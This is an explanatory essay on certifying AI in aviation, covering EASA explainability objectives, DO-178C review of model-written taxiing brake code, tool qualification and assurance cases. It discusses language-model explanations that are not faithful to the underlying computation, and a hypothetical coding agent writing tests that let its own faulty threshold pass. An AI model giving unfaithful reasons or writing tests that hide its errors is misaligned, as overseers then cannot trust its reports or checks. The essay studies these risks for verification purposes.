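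| 2A, cooperation | Automatic configuration for landing | Enough to work with the system on the pilot's goal |
| 2B, collaboration | Virtual co-pilot | Enough to discuss and agree on a course of action |
| 3A, more autonomous | One person managing several drones | Enough to override a decision |
| 3B, fully autonomous | Flight without a human user | None |

EASA considers an explanation relevant if the pilot can use it to judge whether a decision is appropriate. The explanation might include the system's goal, the circumstances it took into account, the weight it gave each factor, or the source of its data. Two pilots assessing the weather, for example, need to know whether they are relying on the same source.

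When the system should explain itself depends on what it is about to do. If it can lower the undercarriage, it should inform the crew before doing so, because lowering it changes how the aircraft flies. It can explain decisions with long-term effects while it acts. In an emergency that leaves no time to read, it can explain afterwards. Pilots should also be able to request more detail, and their training should teach them enough about the system to interpret some of its actions without an explanation.

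EASA also lets the amount of detail depend on the user's trust, since a pilot who trusts a system may accept a shorter explanation. Shorter explanations take less of the pilot's attention, but a pilot who trusts a faulty system may need the missing detail most. A separate objective partly offsets this risk by requiring a timely warning when operating conditions are unsafe.

A language model could give a reason that is clear, relevant and on time but not faithful. Objective EXP-17 should prevent this by requiring the company to ensure that each explanation is valid. But the objective is a single sentence, and EASA suggests no means of complying with it, though it does for the objectives on clarity, relevance, detail and timing. This gap matters for products such as FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system that compares options for the crew. According to AVweb, its maker says the software should make its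 reasoning traceable to the pilots. A trace could be easy for pilots to follow and still differ from the computation that ranked the options.

### How DO-178C checks a line of code

A language model that writes code on a developer's computer doesn't run on the aircraft, so the objectives for pilots and flight recorders don't apply to it. The code it writes falls under DO-178C, a 2011 standard that American and European authorities accept as a way to show that airborne software meets their rules. The standard assigns software a level from A to E according to the worst effect of a failure, with level A for software whose failure could be catastrophic.

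At the stricter levels, the work proceeds as follows:

1. Engineers write high-level requirements for the software and refine them into low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information.
2. Reviewers compare the code with the low-level requirements and check the links between them. At levels A and B, someone other than the author has to check that the code complies.
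3. Testers derive tests from the requirements, not from the code.
4. They measure the structural coverage of those tests. Level C requires every statement to run. Level B also requires every decision to come out both ways. Level A requires evidence that each condition within a decision can change the result by itself.

Suppose the braking routine stops an aircraft that taxis by itself. It must brake if the system is on and an obstacle is less than 25 metres ahead, but a language model wrote `if system_on and distance_m < 15: brake()`. Four tests give these results:

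| Test | System | Obstacle | Required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On | 10 m | Brake | Brake |
| 2 | Off | 10 m | Don't brake | Don't brake |
| 3 | On | 30 m | Don't brake | Don't brake |
| 4 | On | 24 m | Brake | Doesn't brake |

The first three tests pass and achieve full coverage, even for level A. Tests 1 and 2 show that the switch can change the result, and tests 1 and 3 show the same for the distance. Only the fourth test, which is close to the limit in the requirement, reveals the error. A reviewer would also find it by comparing the 15 in the code with the 25 in the requirement, and neither the test nor the review requires knowing why the model wrote 15.

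Coverage is better at finding code that nobody requested. If the model had added an exception that ignores obstacles below 5 kilometres per hour, tests derived from the requirements might never run it. The team would then have to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the exception should not exist.

If the team keeps the exception, it becomes a derived requirement, one that goes beyond the higher-level requirements. DO-178C does require the team to state why a derived requirement exists and to send both the requirement and the reason to the people who assess the whole system's safety. The reason might be that the distance sensor is unreliable at low speed. A language model could draft that reason, but reviewers would have to check it against sensor data. If the reason is true, it supports the requirement even if it did not influence the model when it wrote the exception.

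The model's account of why it wrote a line therefore earns no certification credit by itself, and neither does a human programmer's. The model's account can still save reviewers time. If a coding agent reports that it took the value 15 from an old comment, a reviewer knows which other values to check first.

### When the code-writing tool needs qualification

Engineers who check generated code as DO-178C requires don't have to prove that the language model is reliable, but they do if they skip a required check because they trust the model. The standard requires them to qualify a tool when it eliminates, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output as the standard demands. EASA applies the same principle to AI tools. A tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output, but if a safety-related activity relies on unverified output, the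 required level of qualification depends on the risk.

DO-330, a companion standard, describes how to qualify a tool. There are five levels, of which 1 is the strictest, and DO-178C assigns them according to the tool's use and the level of the software:

| Use of the tool | Software level A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the flying software, so it could introduce an error | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
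| It automates a check, and the team also uses the result to drop or reduce other steps | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| It automates a check and could miss an error | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A team that used a language model's code in level A software without verifying it would have to qualify the model at the strictest level, which is about as demanding as developing level A software. The team would have to specify what the model must do and show that its implementation meets those requirements. As with the braking network, nobody can trace a language model's weights to requirements. Explanations of each line of code would not solve this problem, because they would also be unverified output.

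Letting a model write the tests creates a subtler problem. A coding agent that takes 15 metres from an outdated comment could write a test that expects no braking at 20 metres, and the code would pass with full coverage. A person who traces that test to the requirement would notice the contradiction. But if the team relies on the agent's tests without checking them, the agent is doing verification work and needs to be qualified for it. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists trustworthy AI tools as a separate strand of the agency's work for 2024 to 2027, so more specific rules may follow.

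### Explanations as evidence in an assurance case

When an aircraft carries a neural network, reviewers have no low-level requirements to compare with the weights, and full structural coverage provides little evidence of safety. The argument that the network is safe has to rest on other evidence. Engineers often present such an argument as an assurance case, which breaks the claim that a system is safe into smaller claims and supports each with evidence.

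McDermid and colleagues propose using explanations as part of that evidence. Before a system enters service, explanations of the whole model can help justify the choice of model and training data to a regulator. Afterwards, explanations of single outputs can show whether the assumptions in the case still hold, so engineers can update it. The researchers expect explanations to become more important because they doubt that other assurance methods for machine learning will ever match the rigour of those for conventional software.

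McDermid and colleagues insist that people must still justify the developers' choices. A saliency map may show that a taxiing aircraft's network responds to vehicles and not to painted markings, but it does not show whether the training data included enough fog. They also warn that an explanation that looks more rigorous or complete than it is leads to unjustified trust.

Such a map is more useful for challenging the case than for supporting it. If it suggests that the network relies on painted markings, engineers can repaint some and see whether the aircraft still stops. If it highlights only vehicles, the network may still use markings in a way the map doesn't show.

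Some researchers would allow only interpretable models for critical decisions. McDermid and colleagues prefer to weigh interpretability against performance. They doubt that drivers of automated cars would benefit from explanations in real time, so they think a more powerful model could be justified if investigators can analyse its decisions after an incident. EASA's view that explanations can be delayed in an emergency is consistent with this, but an explanation given after a crash helps only investigators.

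*Explainable AI* (2026) presents a choice between "trust by performance" and "trust by understanding". In the second, auditors assess explanations as well as performance, which should help them find biases and unsafe behaviour before these cause harm. This works only if the explanations are correct, so an assurance case that relies on them also needs evidence that they are.

### Certifying the explanation as well as the prediction

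One way to provide such evidence is to test explanations for faithfulness and stability before approval. Stability means that nearly identical inputs with the same output receive nearly the same explanation. If a taxiing aircraft brakes for a baggage cart and the stated reason changes from "vehicle" to "shadow" a tenth of a second later, a pilot can't make much use of either explanation.

An explanation can easily be stable without being faithful. If a system gives "obstacle ahead" as its reason every time it brakes, its explanation is stable, but it is unfaithful when the system brakes because of a shadow. A faithful explanation can also be unstable, because the network may rely on different parts of two similar images. A change in the explanation is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not prove there is an error.

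Engineers could test an explanation's faithfulness by removing the named obstacle from recorded images and checking whether the network still brakes, then comparing the result with removing something irrelevant. If all of n randomly chosen cases pass, then with 95% confidence the true failure rate is below about 3/n. So 300 passes without a failure support a claim of at most 1% failures, and 3,000 support 0.1%.

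This calculation assumes that the test cases resemble those in operation, and that assumption may fail at a new airport or in unfamiliar weather. A correct explanation can also fail the test if either of two obstacles alone would make the network brake, as with the two comments that each lead a model to write 15.

An average failure rate for explanations can also be the wrong number for the assurance case. Suppose a cockpit assistant gives dangerous advice on one flight in 10,000, and the engineers assume that pilots will reject it unless the explanation misleads them. If 1% of explanations mislead, pilots would follow dangerous advice on one flight in a million. But explanations may be worse when the advice is wrong, as the chains of thought in FaithCoT-Bench were. If the benchmark's 52% rate for wrong answers applied to dangerous advice, pilots would follow it on about one flight in 19,000.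 The engineers would need to measure the failure rate on cases where the advice is wrong, which are the hardest to collect.

### Justifying the program instead of explaining the model

An explanation of generated code can describe the program rather than the model, which avoids the problem of faithfulness to the model. In August 2025, Xu, Feng and colleagues argued in *Intelligent Coding Systems Should Write Programs with Justifications* that such systems should provide a clear justification with each program, especially for users who cannot read the code. They want the justification to suit the way the user thinks and to match what the program does. They consider existing methods insufficient, including formal verification, which proves properties of programs mathematically. They recommend research on combining language models with symbolic rules to check automatically whether the justification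 and the program agree.

Their second condition concerns whether the justification is faithful to the program, not to the computation that produced the program. If the justification for the taxiing routine states that the routine brakes whenever the system is on and an obstacle is less than 25 metres ahead, anyone can test that claim. If the code contains `distance_m < 15`, an obstacle at 20 metres refutes it. If the threshold in the code is 25, a proof can cover every possible distance. The evidence is equally good whatever process produced it, as with Khan's certificates for satellite plans.

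A justification can also reveal an error in the requirement, which tests derived from that requirement would miss. Suppose the model writes 25 and adds: "At 20 knots and a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared, the aircraft stops within 22 metres." A reviewer can check the arithmetic:

- 20 knots is about 10.3 metres per second.
- The braking distance is 10.3² / (2 × 2.5), or about 21.2 metres.

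The calculation is correct, but it leaves out the time before the brakes take effect. A delay of half a second adds about 5.1 metres, so the aircraft needs more than 26 metres to stop, and the required limit of 25 metres is too short. It doesn't matter whether the model used this calculation to choose the number or wrote it afterwards.

The reviewer still has to verify the assumptions. No analysis of the code can show that the aircraft decelerates at 2.5 metres per second squared on a wet taxiway, so someone has to test the brakes. A justification also covers only the properties it states. A routine proven to brake when it should may still brake when it shouldn't, and the model may have added something unrelated elsewhere in the file. Finding such problems requires review and coverage analysis.

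A justification of the corrected routine also does not show where the original 15 came from. If the agent took it from an outdated specification, it may have used other values from the same document in routines whose requirements are less precise. To find those values, an engineer would need the session log and reruns with the document changed.
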